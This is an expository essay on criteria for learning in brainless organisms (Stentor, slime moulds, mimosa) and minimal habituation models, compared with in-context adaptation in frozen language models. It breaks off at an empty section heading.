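# Minimal criteria for learning in simple organisms, applied to in-context adaptation in language models

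## Basal cognition, frozen weights and definitions of learning

Basal cognition is the study of sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in organisms without brains, and of how those capacities evolved. These organisms include bacteria, single-celled pond life, slime moulds and plants. Biologists have debated whether any of them learn since the early twentieth century. Their debate has led to experimental tests that distinguish learning from things that resemble it, such as tiredness or a dulled sense organ.

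Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a similar problem. Training sets a model's numerical parameters, called weights, which stay fixed, or frozen, in ordinary use. Yet the same model answers a question differently when worked examples come before it. Machine-learning researchers usually call this in-context learning. The more neutral term "in-context adaptation" covers any change in a model's outputs that earlier parts of the current text cause while the weights stay fixed. It leaves open whether the change is learning.

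Biologists also disagree over the word "learning". Audrey Dussutour, who studies slime moulds at the French research agency CNRS, suggested in The Scientist's *Can single cells learn* (2021) that people get upset "because we call it learning", and that she would be as happy with "adaptation". Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, objected in the same article that using different words for different organisms hides what they have in common. "Adaptation" can also be confusing, since physiologists use "sensory adaptation" for a loss of sensitivity in the receptors, which is a different process.

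### Organisms without brains

*On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) describes two common ways to ask where cognition begins. Philosophers tend to start from a definition and check which organisms meet it. Researchers in basal cognition work backwards along the evolutionary tree, looking for processes that do the same job as human cognitive capacities or share an origin with them. They treat cognition as a toolkit of perception, memory, learning, anticipation, decision-making, behaviour and valence (sorting things into good and bad for the organism). Researchers had already reported all of these capacities in bacteria. The premise, as the slime mould review *Thoughts from the forest floor* puts it, is that complex cognition had to evolve from something simpler.

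Some critics of basal cognition whom Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims discuss see no firm evidence that "memory" in a cell without neurons is anything like the memory that cognitive scientists study. Another objection is that the same mathematical model may fit a bacterium and an animal while leaving out how the two are related. This objection is stronger for a language model, which shares no ancestors with a slime mould, so the two can only be compared by function.

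Five organisms recur in the experiments. Stentor is a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself to pond plants and contracts into a ball when something touches it. *Cell learning* (Tang and Marshall, 2018) describes a species that grows up to a millimetre long. Paramecium, also a single cell, feeds on bacteria and swims by beating a coat of hair-like cilia. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is one giant cell with many nuclei, and can spread to the size of a dinner plate as it crawls in search of food. *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves at a touch. The garden pea is included because of a contested experiment in which seedlings appeared to grow towards a signal that had predicted light.

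### Jennings and Loeb

The physiologist Jacques Loeb held that much of what animals do consists of tropisms, movements that an outside force such as light, gravity or an electric current imposes on the body. The idea came from botany. In *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct*, Loeb (1918) explained how it would work in an insect attracted to light. When one eye receives more light than the other, chemical reactions run faster in that eye and the muscles connected to it tighten. The insect turns until both eyes receive the same amount. Muscle tension is then equal on the two sides, and the insect walks straight to the light. On Loeb's account, "the animal is forced to go where carried by its legs", even if an onlooker sees purpose in the movement. He pointed out that certain insects with one eye blackened go round in circles, and that people don't attribute curiosity to plants when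 they bend towards a window.

The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings had come to a different view by watching individual cells for long stretches. In his best-known experiment, he let a cloud of carmine, a red dye in fine grains, drift onto the mouth end of *Stentor roeseli*. The cell carried on as normal at first, then bent away, always towards the same side of its body. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed its cilia to drive them off. If that failed, it contracted into the tube it lives in for about half a minute. When it stretched out and met carmine again, it skipped the earlier steps and contracted at once. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it detached and swam away.

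The stimulus and the surroundings had stayed the same, so Jennings concluded that the cell must have changed. He assumed at least five "physiological states" to account for the five reactions, and he argued that exhaustion could not explain them. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) recounts that he compared the change with learning because it was useful: "after experience the organism reacts in a more effective way than before". This was awkward for Loeb, because biologists generally regarded a tropism as a fixed, unlearned link between a stimulus and a response.

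Loeb rejected such explanations. He called "physiological states" vague and complained that talk of them, or of "trial and error", had never led to an exact quantitative experiment. He had a point, because a state inferred from a reaction does little to explain that reaction until somebody can measure the state or use it to predict something new.

Jennings's observation has been replicated. Reynierse and Walsh had failed to reproduce his sequence, and most specialists dismissed it, although the pair had used a different species of Stentor. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, used Jennings's species, irritated the cells with plastic beads and recorded them on video. They found the hierarchy of reactions he had described, and the choice between contracting and detaching resembled a fair coin toss. But a built-in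 programme that steps through stronger and stronger reactions for as long as the irritation lasts could produce the same hierarchy, so the replication alone does not establish whether the behaviour is learning.

### How a frozen model produces text

Jennings had to infer a hidden change from outward behaviour, but with a language model researchers can identify exactly which quantities change and which do not.

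Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Because the pick usually involves chance, a model can answer the same question differently without having changed, so evidence of in-context adaptation has to be a shift in the probabilities.

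Earlier text influences later text through an operation called attention. In each layer, the model multiplies the numbers for each token by fixed weights to get three new lists: a query, a key and a value. For the token at position t, it compares that token's query q with the key k of every token up to and including t. Each comparison yields a share a:

aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

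Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and the sum over j runs over all positions up to t. The shares add up to one, and the operation uses them to average the earlier values v: Σᵢ aₜᵢvᵢ. A token therefore contributes a lot to the result if its key closely matches the current query, and almost nothing if the match is poor. The shares depend on the text, but the weights that generate the queries, keys and values are the same for every text.

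A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they never need revising when more text arrives. The software can store them in what is called the key-value cache. The cache saves time but adds no information beyond what the weights and the text determine, so a computer that discarded it could rebuild it by processing the same text again. In dynamical systems, a state is a quantity that changes as the system runs, and a parameter is a constant in the rule by which it changes. The contents of the cache are therefore state, and the weights are parameters.

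Suppose a text gives remarks about restaurants made-up labels: "Warm bread, kind waiter: foo. Cold soup, long wait: bar. Lovely terrace: foo. Burnt fish:". A capable model will very probably continue with "bar", though it would give "bar" only a tiny probability after "Burnt fish:" alone. The calculation at the last colon uses the cached keys and values of the earlier remarks, and no link between bad meals and "bar" has entered the weights.

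The context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Text that falls outside it no longer has any effect. When a user clears the conversation, the cache is cleared too, and the model processes the next text with the same weights as before. Some chatbots appear to remember people between conversations. They can do this by saving notes and inserting them into the new context, in which case the model has to adapt again from written text.

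### What counts as learning

Jennings's cell and the frozen model both respond in a way that depends on what has happened to them. Whether either has learned depends partly on how learning is defined. In *Embracing multiple definitions of learning*, Barron, Hebets and colleagues (2015) collected more than fifty definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. They explain the variety by noting that researchers can rarely measure learning directly, so each field defines it through something its own methods can detect. An ecologist who models the evolution of birdsong needs to know that behaviour changed and has little use for the physiology, while a neuroscientist can measure the physiology and wants a definition that mentions it. Barron and colleagues think most of the definitions fit under one broad idea, a structured updating of a system's properties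 through the processing of new information, and they advise researchers to state which narrower sense they mean.

The most familiar definitions of learning are behavioural. Gershman and colleagues define it broadly as any persistent and adaptive change in an organism's behaviour as a function of its experience. They admit that this includes too much, such as maturation and passing shifts in motivation. Other writers deal with this problem by listing exceptions. The review *Learning in Plants*, for instance, excludes changes due to development, fatigue, adaptation or daily rhythms, along with temporary fluctuations. Tang and Marshall use a much less demanding definition, in which a cell can learn if past experience changes the probability that it will perform one behaviour rather than another. They don't specify how long the change must last or whether it must be useful.

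Persistence is hard to apply as a condition because none of these definitions gives a minimum time. An hour is a long time for some cells. In a language model, an adaptation can last through a long conversation and then disappear when the context is cleared, so anyone who applies the condition has to say whether persistence means lasting through further input or surviving the loss of the context.

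In *What is learning?* (2013), De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors proposed defining learning as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. The definition is functional, meaning that it refers only to causes in the environment and effects on behaviour. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment. It can be the same stimulus occurring several times, two stimuli occurring together even once, or an action having a consequence. By this definition, a person who jumps at a single loud bang has not learned anything.

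The functional definition drops two of the behavioural conditions, minimum duration and benefit to the organism, but it requires evidence about what caused the change. De Houwer and colleagues give the example of the grip reflex, which makes newborn babies close their hands around anything that touches the palm. The reflex disappears with age, but this counts as learning only if repeated touching caused it, rather than brain maturation that would have happened anyway. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the amount of touching and keep everything else constant. Such control is seldom possible with babies but easy with a language model's prompt.

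The definition originally applied to living organisms. De Houwer and Sean Hughes later extended it to other systems, including machines. In *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer told the Association for Psychological Science that defining learning as the storage of information makes comparison very difficult, because different systems probably store information by different mechanisms.

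Mechanistic definitions start from that storage. They identify learning with a change inside the organism, and behaviour is only a sign of that change. Gershman and colleagues distinguish two traditions. In one, which runs from empiricist philosophy through behaviourism to neural networks, learning means forming associations or strengthening connections, such as the synapses between neurons. In the other, learning means extracting information from experience and storing it in memory for later computations to use. Learning in the first sense therefore requires a changed connection, while learning in the second requires information, stored in any physical form, that affects future behaviour.

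The main argument for defining learning by internal changes is that an animal can learn without showing it. Rats that explore a maze with no food in it show no obvious change in behaviour, but once food appears they learn where it is faster than rats without that experience, so something must have changed in them during the exploration. De Houwer and colleagues reply that their definition can handle this, because a cause may come long before its effect, though they accept that nobody can say the rat has learned until its behaviour changes. They object that mechanistic definitions are very hard to check, since it is unclear what changes in an organism or how to detect it. The difficulty is different with a language model. Every weight and every number in the cache can be inspected, and the weights stay fixed while the cache fills, but it is unclear which of those numbers should count as a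 connection or a memory.

Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, try to combine the two approaches. On their definition, a system learns when processing information from its environment changes its properties, so that both its range of possible behaviour and its reaction to that same information are different afterwards. They intend the definition to cover machines, and they avoid the word "experience" partly because few people would accept that computers have any. They also warn that a purely structural definition, such as a change in the connection weights of a neural network, may be too narrow to use across disciplines. They leave open which properties must change, which is the question in dispute for a frozen model.

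### Non-associative and associative learning

De Houwer and colleagues classify learning by the type of regularity that causes it. Non-associative learning comes from regularities in a single stimulus. Its best-known form is habituation, in which a response weakens as a harmless stimulus repeats, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. In sensitization, stimulation strengthens responses. Associative learning comes from a relation between events. In classical (Pavlovian) conditioning, a neutral stimulus such as a light reliably comes before one that matters, such as food, until the light alone produces a response. In operant conditioning, the relation is between an action and its consequence.

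The word "associative" here describes what happened in the environment. It does not imply that an association has formed inside the organism, and Gershman and colleagues stress that even Pavlovian conditioning cannot be explained so simply. The distinction has mattered a great deal in the study of single cells. Jennings believed that a response could transfer from one stimulus to another by association, but he had little evidence, and the prevailing view after him was that single cells are capable only of non-associative learning.

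The two types are easy to confuse. A dog that salivates at a light after many pairings of light and food may have learned that the light predicts food, or it may salivate more readily at everything because it has received so much food. De Houwer and colleagues describe the standard control, in which other dogs get the same number of lights and meals, but never together. If those dogs salivate at the light just as much, the pairing made no difference. The restaurant example needs the same control, with the same remarks and labels but no consistent match between them. Any claim that a cell or a model has learned an association has to be tested against the effects of repeated exposure without the pairing, so the tests for habituation come first.

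## Telling habituation from fatigue and sensory adaptation

If an experimenter taps a dish of Stentor once a minute, fewer and fewer of the cells contract. The cells may have learned to ignore the tap, but motor fatigue or sensory adaptation would produce the same decline. In motor fatigue, the cells run out of whatever powers a contraction, much as a weightlifter's muscles give out by the tenth lift. In sensory adaptation, their touch receptors respond less to the tap, much as people may stop smelling fresh paint because their smell receptors no longer react to it.

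The review *Habituation to pain* quotes the modern definition of habituation as a decline in behaviour that results from repeated stimulation and "does not involve sensory adaptation/sensory fatigue or motor fatigue". A falling response is therefore not enough to show habituation. Earlier researchers made this distinction less carefully, and some fields called habituation itself "adaptation", "extinction" or "fatigue".

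### The ten hallmarks

Thompson and Spencer published the first list of habituation's characteristics in 1966, and Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* reproduces all nine. They based the list mostly on spinal reflexes in cats, which don't require the brain, so the criteria did not presuppose complex cognition. In August 2007 a group of specialists met to revise the list. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin et al., 2009) changed only a few items substantially and added a tenth, on long-term habituation. Dissegna's doctoral thesis on habituation in chicks, bumblebees and crayfish includes the full revised list.

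| Hallmark | Which rival explanations does it exclude? |
|---|---|
| 1. Decline: repetition lowers the response to a steady level, sometimes after an initial rise | None. Tired effectors and dulled receptors give the same curve. |
| 2. Spontaneous recovery: the response returns, at least partly, after a break | Permanent injury. Fatigue and sensory adaptation also wear off with rest. |
| 3. Potentiation: after several rounds of repetition and recovery, the decline is faster or deeper | Fatigue and adaptation, but only if recovery between rounds was complete. |
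| 4. Frequency: closely spaced stimuli give a faster or deeper decline, and a faster recovery once the response has levelled off | The faster decline excludes nothing. The faster recovery counts against simple fatigue, because harder work should need a longer rest. |
| 5. Intensity: weaker stimuli give a faster or deeper decline, and very strong ones may give none | It counts against simple forms of both, since strong stimuli should tire effectors and dull receptors more. |
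| 6. Accumulation: further stimuli still have effects after the response has levelled off, such as a delayed recovery | Motor fatigue, if the response had stopped altogether. Receptors could still be losing sensitivity. |
| 7. Stimulus specificity: the response to the repeated stimulus falls more than the response to a new one | Motor fatigue, if both stimuli produce the same movement. Sensory adaptation, only if both act on the same receptors. |
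| 8. Dishabituation: a different stimulus brings back the response to the original one | Motor fatigue. Sensory adaptation too, unless the different stimulus has made the organism more excitable in general. |
| 9. Habituation of dishabituation: the different stimulus loses this effect when it is repeated | None, as far as the first decline is concerned. |
| 10. Long-term habituation: some of the effects last for hours, days or weeks | Fatigue and adaptation that pass quickly, but not lasting injury or changes in growth. |

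Most of these hallmarks count against only the simplest explanations based on fatigue or sensory adaptation. A sceptic can usually propose some resource that depletes and recovers at the right rate to fit the data. Specificity and dishabituation are harder to explain away, because they can show that the supposedly fatigued or adapted parts still work.

Thompson and Spencer's seventh hallmark in 1966 was that habituation to one stimulus generalizes to others. In the revised version, the emphasis is on habituation being partly specific to the repeated stimulus. Both can be true, because a response can fall a lot for the original stimulus and a little for similar ones. But only the stimulus-specific part of the decline helps to exclude fatigue, because a tired muscle responds weakly whatever the stimulus.

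### Bringing in a second stimulus

The tests for specificity and dishabituation both use a second stimulus, and researchers often confuse them. To test specificity, an experimenter compares the response to the new stimulus with the response to the old one. To test dishabituation, the experimenter presents the new stimulus, then presents the old one again and checks whether the response to the old one has risen. The new stimulus doesn't have to produce any response itself. According to the revised list, many studies, including work on how infants acquire language, have mislabeled the specificity test as a dishabituation test.

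An experiment in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* shows how the specificity test works. Rats learned to make a response that switched on a light at the front of their chamber. In a one-hour session, their responding fell during the first half hour. For the second half hour, the same response switched on a light at the back instead, and the rats responded more than they had at baseline. They were evidently not too tired to respond, and a general loss of visual sensitivity can't explain the decline either, because it would have affected their response to both lights.

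The result is less clear with other pairs of stimuli. *Auditory habituation to simple tones* reports brain responses to short trains of tones in children and adults. In the adults, the response fell between the first and fifth tones and rose again for a tone of a different pitch. When the original tone returned, however, the response had not significantly recovered, so the adults showed specificity without dishabituation. The paper's explanation for the missing dishabituation is that the new tone may have been too similar to the old one. Different pitches most strongly excite different places along the inner ear, so specificity to pitch does not by itself show where the change took place.

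A test of dishabituation needs a control for spontaneous recovery, since the response might have returned during the delay without the new stimulus. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* includes this control. The experimenters gave fruit flies repeated puffs of an odour that makes them jump. When the flies stopped jumping, they shook some of them hard, left others alone, and tested both groups with the odour again. When the training puffs had come a minute or more apart, the shaken flies jumped more than the rested ones. At shorter intervals the two groups scored about the same, which suggested fatigue. The same reflex in the same species can therefore show dishabituation or not depending on the timing, so a finding of habituation applies only to the conditions tested.

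### Dishabituation as added sensitization

Groves and Thompson's 1970 dual-process theory explains dishabituation as added sensitization rather than a reversal of habituation. According to the theory, repeated stimulation sets off two independent processes. One weakens the particular pathway from the stimulus to the response. The other, sensitization, raises the organism's general excitability, and does so more when the stimulus is strong. The observed response combines the two effects, which is why some responses rise before they fall. A loud noise after habituation leaves the pathway weakened but briefly raises excitability, so the organism responds more strongly the next time the old stimulus is presented.

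In rival theories, beginning with Sokolov's in the 1960s, the nervous system stores a model of the repeated stimulus and responds less the more closely the incoming signal matches it. In Wagner's later version, the match depends on whether short-term memory already holds the stimulus. Dissegna favours these theories, in which habituation and dishabituation depend on the same memory.

The choice between these theories affects how much a dishabituation test can show. Suppose that a touch produces a receptor signal of 10 units, and that an animal withdraws whenever the signal exceeds 6. After many touches the receptors have lost sensitivity, the signal is only 4, and the animal stays still. A loud bang then startles the animal and lowers its threshold to 3. The receptors have not recovered, so the next touch still produces a signal of 4, but the animal now withdraws. The test rules out motor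 fatigue, because the animal could still move, but it does not rule out sensory adaptation.

Some evidence fits the dual-process theory. Stahlman (2011) habituated crabs to a visual stimulus resembling a predator, then played them a noise. A ten-second noise at 89 decibels produced no significant dishabituation, but a fifty-second noise at 95 decibels brought the withdrawal response back. A general arousal process should depend on intensity in this way, though Stahlman thought distraction was also involved.

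The main challenge to the view that dishabituation is a form of sensitization came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when touched. Poon and Young (2006), in *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*, review studies that found small behavioural and cellular differences between the two in this animal. Later work traced these differences to an interaction between habituation and inhibition in certain pathways, and Poon and Young conclude that dishabituation may be sensitization in a form that habituation controls. Evidence from development is harder to reconcile with this view. Dissegna recounts that Rankin and Carew found habituation first in young *Aplysia*, dishabituation a few days later, and sensitization only after several more weeks. If dishabituation were ordinary sensitization, it would be unlikely to appear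 weeks before other sensitization does.

The question remains open, but an experimenter can control for general arousal by giving the strong stimulus to a second group that has not habituated. If that group's responses rise just as much, arousal is enough to explain the result.

### *Stentor coeruleus* and the tapped dish

The most thorough work on a single cell concerns *Stentor coeruleus*, a relative of the species that Jennings watched. In Wood's classic 1969 experiments, the cells contracted less often as identical taps continued, and they stopped sooner when the taps were weak. Wood also found that how far a cell habituated depended on the number and pattern of taps, not on the number of times it had contracted. This is strong evidence against motor fatigue, which should depend on how much work the cell has done.

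Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023), in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, automated the procedure and tracked individual cells. They fixed a small dish of cells to a steel ruler clamped at one end. An electromagnet pulled the free end down once a minute, and an adjustable stop controlled how far it moved and so how hard it jolted the cells. In most of the experiments, the cells had eight hours to settle before the first tap.

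Across the whole dish, the share of cells contracting fell gradually, as Wood had reported. But a typical cell contracted at most taps for a while, then abruptly changed to contracting at few of them. To check for this abrupt change, the researchers treated every tap in a cell's record as a possible break and looked for the one where the contraction rates before and after differed most. They found a statistically significant drop in 20 of 22 cells, and no sign of a second drop in any of them.

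A population's average response can decline smoothly even when each cell stops responding abruptly. If each of 100 responsive cells has a one in ten chance of switching off at every tap, then on average 90 still respond after one tap, 81 after two and about 73 after three.

Rajan and colleagues turned this into a model with two states. A cell contracts with a high probability P₁ in the responsive state and a low probability P₂ in the unresponsive one. Between taps it moves from the first state to the second with probability p₁₂, and back again with probability p₂₁. The average response then falls exponentially, over a characteristic time τ, to a steady level Pₛ:

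τ = 1 / (p₁₂ + p₂₁)

Pₛ = (P₂p₁₂ + P₁p₂₁) / (p₁₂ + p₂₁)

When p₂₁ is close to zero, as it was while the taps continued, nearly every cell ends up unresponsive and Pₛ is close to P₂. Weaker taps raised p₁₂, so cells became unresponsive sooner.

The researchers acknowledge that the step-finding method sometimes found steps in simulated cells whose responses declined gradually. The timing of the switches is better evidence. If cells have a constant chance of switching, their waiting times should follow a geometric distribution, which fitted the real cells well but not the simulated ones. A constant chance is hard to reconcile with accumulating fatigue, which should bring a cell that has contracted eight times closer to stopping than one that has contracted twice.

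When tapped much harder, all 20 cells still made a single switch, but most switched between the fifth and tenth taps, as if several hidden steps had to happen first. Something seems to accumulate under strong stimulation, but it need not be exhaustion. Exhaustion should have come sooner with harder taps, yet habituation was several times slower.

In another test, the cells received thirty minutes of taps and then rested for fifteen minutes. By the end of the rest, 90 per cent of the habituated cells were fully responsive again. This implies a recovery rate of about 0.15 per minute, roughly a hundred times the rate during the one-minute gaps between taps. The recovery rate therefore rises with the time since the last tap. Rajan and colleagues compare this to a watchdog timer, an engineering device that resets whenever a signal arrives and acts only when the signals stop.

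Habituated Stentor cells still contract in response to a stronger tap, so their contraction machinery still works. This is often the first evidence people cite for habituation in Stentor, but it is weaker evidence about the receptors, because a receptor that had lost some sensitivity would also respond to a stronger tap.

The receptors do change during habituation. Wood's electrical recordings showed that the signal from the touch-sensitive channels shrinks, while the action potential that follows it stays almost the same. Under a strict reading, the 2009 definition might classify this as sensory adaptation. The best evidence against this is an earlier finding, cited by Rajan and colleagues, that stimulating one region of the cell's surface habituated the whole cell. Untouched receptors also became less responsive, so the change can't be simple wear from each receptor's own use.

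*Habituation to pain* notes that some scholars define changes in the brain and spinal cord separately from changes at the periphery. That works for an animal with nerves running between the two. In a single cell, the same part may detect a tap and retain its effects, so a test based on where the change occurs is of little use. A better test is whether the change depends only on a receptor's own stimulation.

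### *Stentor roeselii* does something else

When repeatedly irritated, *Stentor roeselii*, the species Jennings studied, moves through a sequence of different reactions instead of responding less and less. Dexter and colleagues therefore distinguish the sequence from habituation. It is not conditioning either, because the irritant does not have to be paired with a second stimulus.

The sequence is looser than Jennings's account suggests, and few individuals went through all of it in order. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first, but only 30 of them had bent away or altered their cilia. In a separate count of 44 cases where a cell both contracted and showed one of these milder reactions, the milder reaction came first in 40. Those numbers are far from what a random order would give.

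A cell was equally likely to contract again or detach, no matter how many times it had already contracted, so the tendency to leave does not seem to build up gradually during the last stage. The experimenters watched the cell to decide when to deliver each pulse and did not set aside time to observe undisturbed cells as a control, so the data are better evidence of the order of the reactions than of what triggered each one.

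Reynierse and Walsh's replication failed partly because they were looking for conditioning, so they prodded the cells with a needle as a signal that carmine would follow. They also substituted a different species, *S. coeruleus*, which strongly prefers to swim. In every experimental condition, their cells swam off as soon as the carmine arrived, before they could show the sequence.

### Slime moulds on bitter bridges

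A slime mould slows down when it meets quinine, the bitter substance in tonic water. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) used this to test for habituation in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* describes their procedure. Each slime mould sat on a patch of food, connected to a fresh patch by a bridge of agar jelly. The bridge contained quinine for some slime moulds and was plain for the others. Each slime mould crossed once a day, and the experimenters then moved it to a new arena with a new bridge and more food.

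Over five days, the slime moulds on quinine bridges gradually lost their aversion, and caffeine gave the same result. Slime moulds habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. Dussutour told Quanta Magazine (2018) that they avoided the bridges again after two days without either substance. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* reports that a separate group repeated the quinine experiment and found habituation after four days of training.

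Motor fatigue is an unlikely explanation, even without the caffeine test. The response that declines is a reluctance to cross, so a habituated slime mould moves more readily than before, whereas fatigue would presumably slow it down.

Sensory adaptation is harder to rule out. *Thoughts from the forest floor* concludes that the lack of transfer between quinine and caffeine excludes fatigue and general sensory adaptation. But if slime moulds detect the two substances through different receptors, one set could lose sensitivity while the other did not. Receptors usually recover within a day, which would make this explanation implausible if slime moulds did not absorb and retain some of the chemical they crawl over. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* cites experiments in which this uptake and retention were closely involved in habituation.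 Quinine that remained inside the cell could keep its quinine receptors less sensitive from one day to the next, and the effect would fade as the quinine disappeared.

On that account, a persistent form of sensory adaptation would explain all three main results (the decline, the recovery after two days and the specificity). It would also explain a later finding by Dussutour's team that an untrained slime mould acquires the changed response by fusing with a habituated one, since fusion would pass on the chemical too. The retained chemical might still count as a memory, but that depends on how memory is defined, and the specificity test can't settle it. A dishabituation test would help distinguish habituation from sensory adaptation. Adaptation would be a much weaker explanation if an unrelated disturbance made habituated slime moulds hesitate at quinine again without removing the retained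 quinine, and did not make untrained ones more hesitant too.

### The dispute over mimosa

The sensitive plant folds its leaves when disturbed, which may protect it from being eaten but reduces the light it gets. *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (Gagliano, Renton and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the plant would stop folding in response to a harmless disturbance. The researchers dropped potted plants about 15 centimetres onto a soft surface, in series of sixty drops a few seconds apart. The plants closed their leaves at first but began to leave them open as the drops continued. Plants grown in dim light, where losing light matters more, habituated more strongly. Some plants still showed the effect after a month without drops.

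In 2018 Robert Biegler objected that the experiment had not ruled out fatigue, writing in the journal that had published it. Gagliano, Charles Abramson and Martial Depczynski defended the original conclusion in a reply.

It is reasonable to suspect fatigue because a leaf folds when cells at its base suddenly lose water, and it then needs minutes to reopen fully. Drops a few seconds apart don't give it time to recover, so the folding mechanism could have been exhausted.

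Gagliano and colleagues reported that plants which no longer reacted to the drop still folded their leaves when shaken. This is evidence against fatigue, but it is not decisive, because leaves can fold partly, whereas a contraction in Stentor is all or nothing. A weakened mechanism might still react to a more violent disturbance. To exclude fatigue, the shaken plants should fold as far as plants that have never been dropped, and the shaking should be no stronger a stimulus than the drop. The second condition is difficult to meet, since there is no obvious scale for comparing a fall with a shake.

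The month-long effect is better evidence against fatigue, because a leaf that can reopen in minutes should not stay fatigued for weeks. However, plants that are repeatedly touched or shaken often grow shorter and stiffer, and this change could reduce folding for a long time even if the plant retained nothing specific about drops.

A single experiment could address both problems. After training with drops, some plants would be shaken and others rested for the same length of time, and then both groups would be dropped once more. If the shaken plants folded their leaves at the drop and the rested plants did not, neither an exhausted mechanism nor a stiffer leaf would explain the difference. A third group, shaken but never trained, would show how much of the effect was sensitization.

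## The smallest mechanism that habituates

Flies, single-celled pond organisms and slime moulds share little biological machinery, but all of them respond less to a repeated stimulus and recover when it stops. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2024), in *Minimal motifs for habituating systems*, asked how simple a mechanism can be and still do this. The mechanism they describe has one changing quantity and three constants, and it needs neither neurons nor a living cell.

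### A leaky memory

Call the stimulus u and the response y. The simplest way to make responses decline is to let sensitivity fade with the clock, so that y = u·e^(−αt). But sensitivity would then fade just as much if no stimulus had arrived, and it would never come back. For the response to recover, sensitivity has to depend on recent stimulation. Smart and colleagues therefore added a memory variable, x:

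dx/dt = βu − αx

The stimulus fills x at a rate set by β, and x drains at a rate set by α, like water in a leaking bucket. Input from s units of time ago contributes to x with a weight of βe^(−αs), so older input counts for less. The response depends on both the stimulus and x:

y = u / (1 + x^N)

The stimulus passes through almost unchanged when x is close to zero, and little of it gets through when x is large. N sets how sharp the transition is. Other formulas would also work, such as subtracting x from u and treating negative results as zero. In a cell, x might be the concentration of a molecule that the cell makes in response to the stimulus and breaks down at a steady rate.

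The arithmetic is easier in discrete steps. Suppose x loses a fifth of its value each period and each pulse adds 0.5, so x becomes 0.8x + 0.5. With N = 1 and pulses of size 1, the response is 1/(1 + x), where x is the value just before the pulse.

| Pulse | x just before it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Fourth | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| After many pulses | 2.5 | 0.29 |
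| After ten silent periods | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The response levels off at 0.29 because, when x is 2.5, the leak removes 0.5 each period, as much as a pulse adds. During the silence only the leak operates, so x falls and the response recovers.

If the pulses now start again, the responses are 0.79, 0.58 and 0.48, compared with 1, 0.67 and 0.53 the first time. This meets Smart and colleagues' mathematical criterion for potentiation of habituation, but only because x had not fully drained. Once x has drained completely, the system is back in its starting state, so faster habituation after a full recovery would need a second, slower memory.

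In the terms used earlier for language models, x is a state, and α, β and N are parameters. Only x changes during habituation.

### Why a linear system cannot habituate

Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2024), in *A minimal dynamical system and analog circuit for non-associative learning*, proved that no linear time-invariant system habituates if its output can't go below zero. A system is linear if its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each alone, a property called superposition. It is time-invariant if delaying the input simply delays the response. Linear time-invariant systems are easy to analyse, but the proof rules out those with non-negative output as a simpler mechanism for habituation than the leaky memory.

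Their proof adds a whole series of pulses to a delayed copy of itself, but two taps are enough to see why it works. Suppose one tap produces a response that peaks at 10 and then dies away. By time-invariance, a later tap on its own also produces a peak of 10. By superposition, if both taps occur, the response at the time of the second peak is 10 plus whatever remains of the first. That remainder can't be negative, so the second peak is at least 10, whereas habituation requires it to be less than 10.

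The argument requires that outputs can't be negative. If a mass hangs on a heavily damped spring and the "response" is its velocity, a push sends it one way and the spring slowly pulls it back. This return movement has negative velocity and reduces the effect of the next push, so the peaks decline even though the system is linear. But contraction rates, concentrations and the firing rates of neurons can't be negative.

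In the leaky-memory model, the equation for x is linear because x just adds up weighted pulses. The model can still habituate because the division in its readout is nonlinear. The linearity result is therefore a weak constraint on what can habituate, since most physical components respond nonlinearly somewhere, for example when an enzyme reaches its maximum rate or when a diode blocks current in one direction.

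### Habituation and perfect adaptation

In systems biology, a system shows "perfect adaptation" if, after an input switches on and stays on, the output eventually returns to a fixed level that doesn't depend on the input's strength. The term does not mean a loss of sensitivity in the receptors. It also differs from habituation, which concerns how successive responses to separate pulses compare.

Many biochemical networks have both properties, but neither property implies the other. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026) give counterexamples in both directions in their review, *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*.

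The leaky memory habituates without adapting perfectly. Under a constant input u, x settles at βu/α. If β/α is 2.5 and N is 1, the lasting response is 0.29 for an input of 1 and 0.33 for an input of 2, compared with zero for no input. Other constants can make the lasting response very small, but it doesn't normally disappear.

For the other direction, Smart and colleagues use antithetic integral control, a network in which two regulating molecules remove each other in pairs. Its output returns to the same level under any constant positive input. When the two molecules react slowly (a rate constant of 0.5 in their simulation), its response peaks decline steadily over repeated pulses. When the rate constant is 16, the network still adapts perfectly, but the peaks no longer decline steadily.

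A cell that gets used to constant light may therefore not habituate to flashes, so an experimenter has to test both. Neither result would show whether the change happened in the receptors or downstream of them, since the equations don't include that distinction.

### Hallmarks that need extra parts

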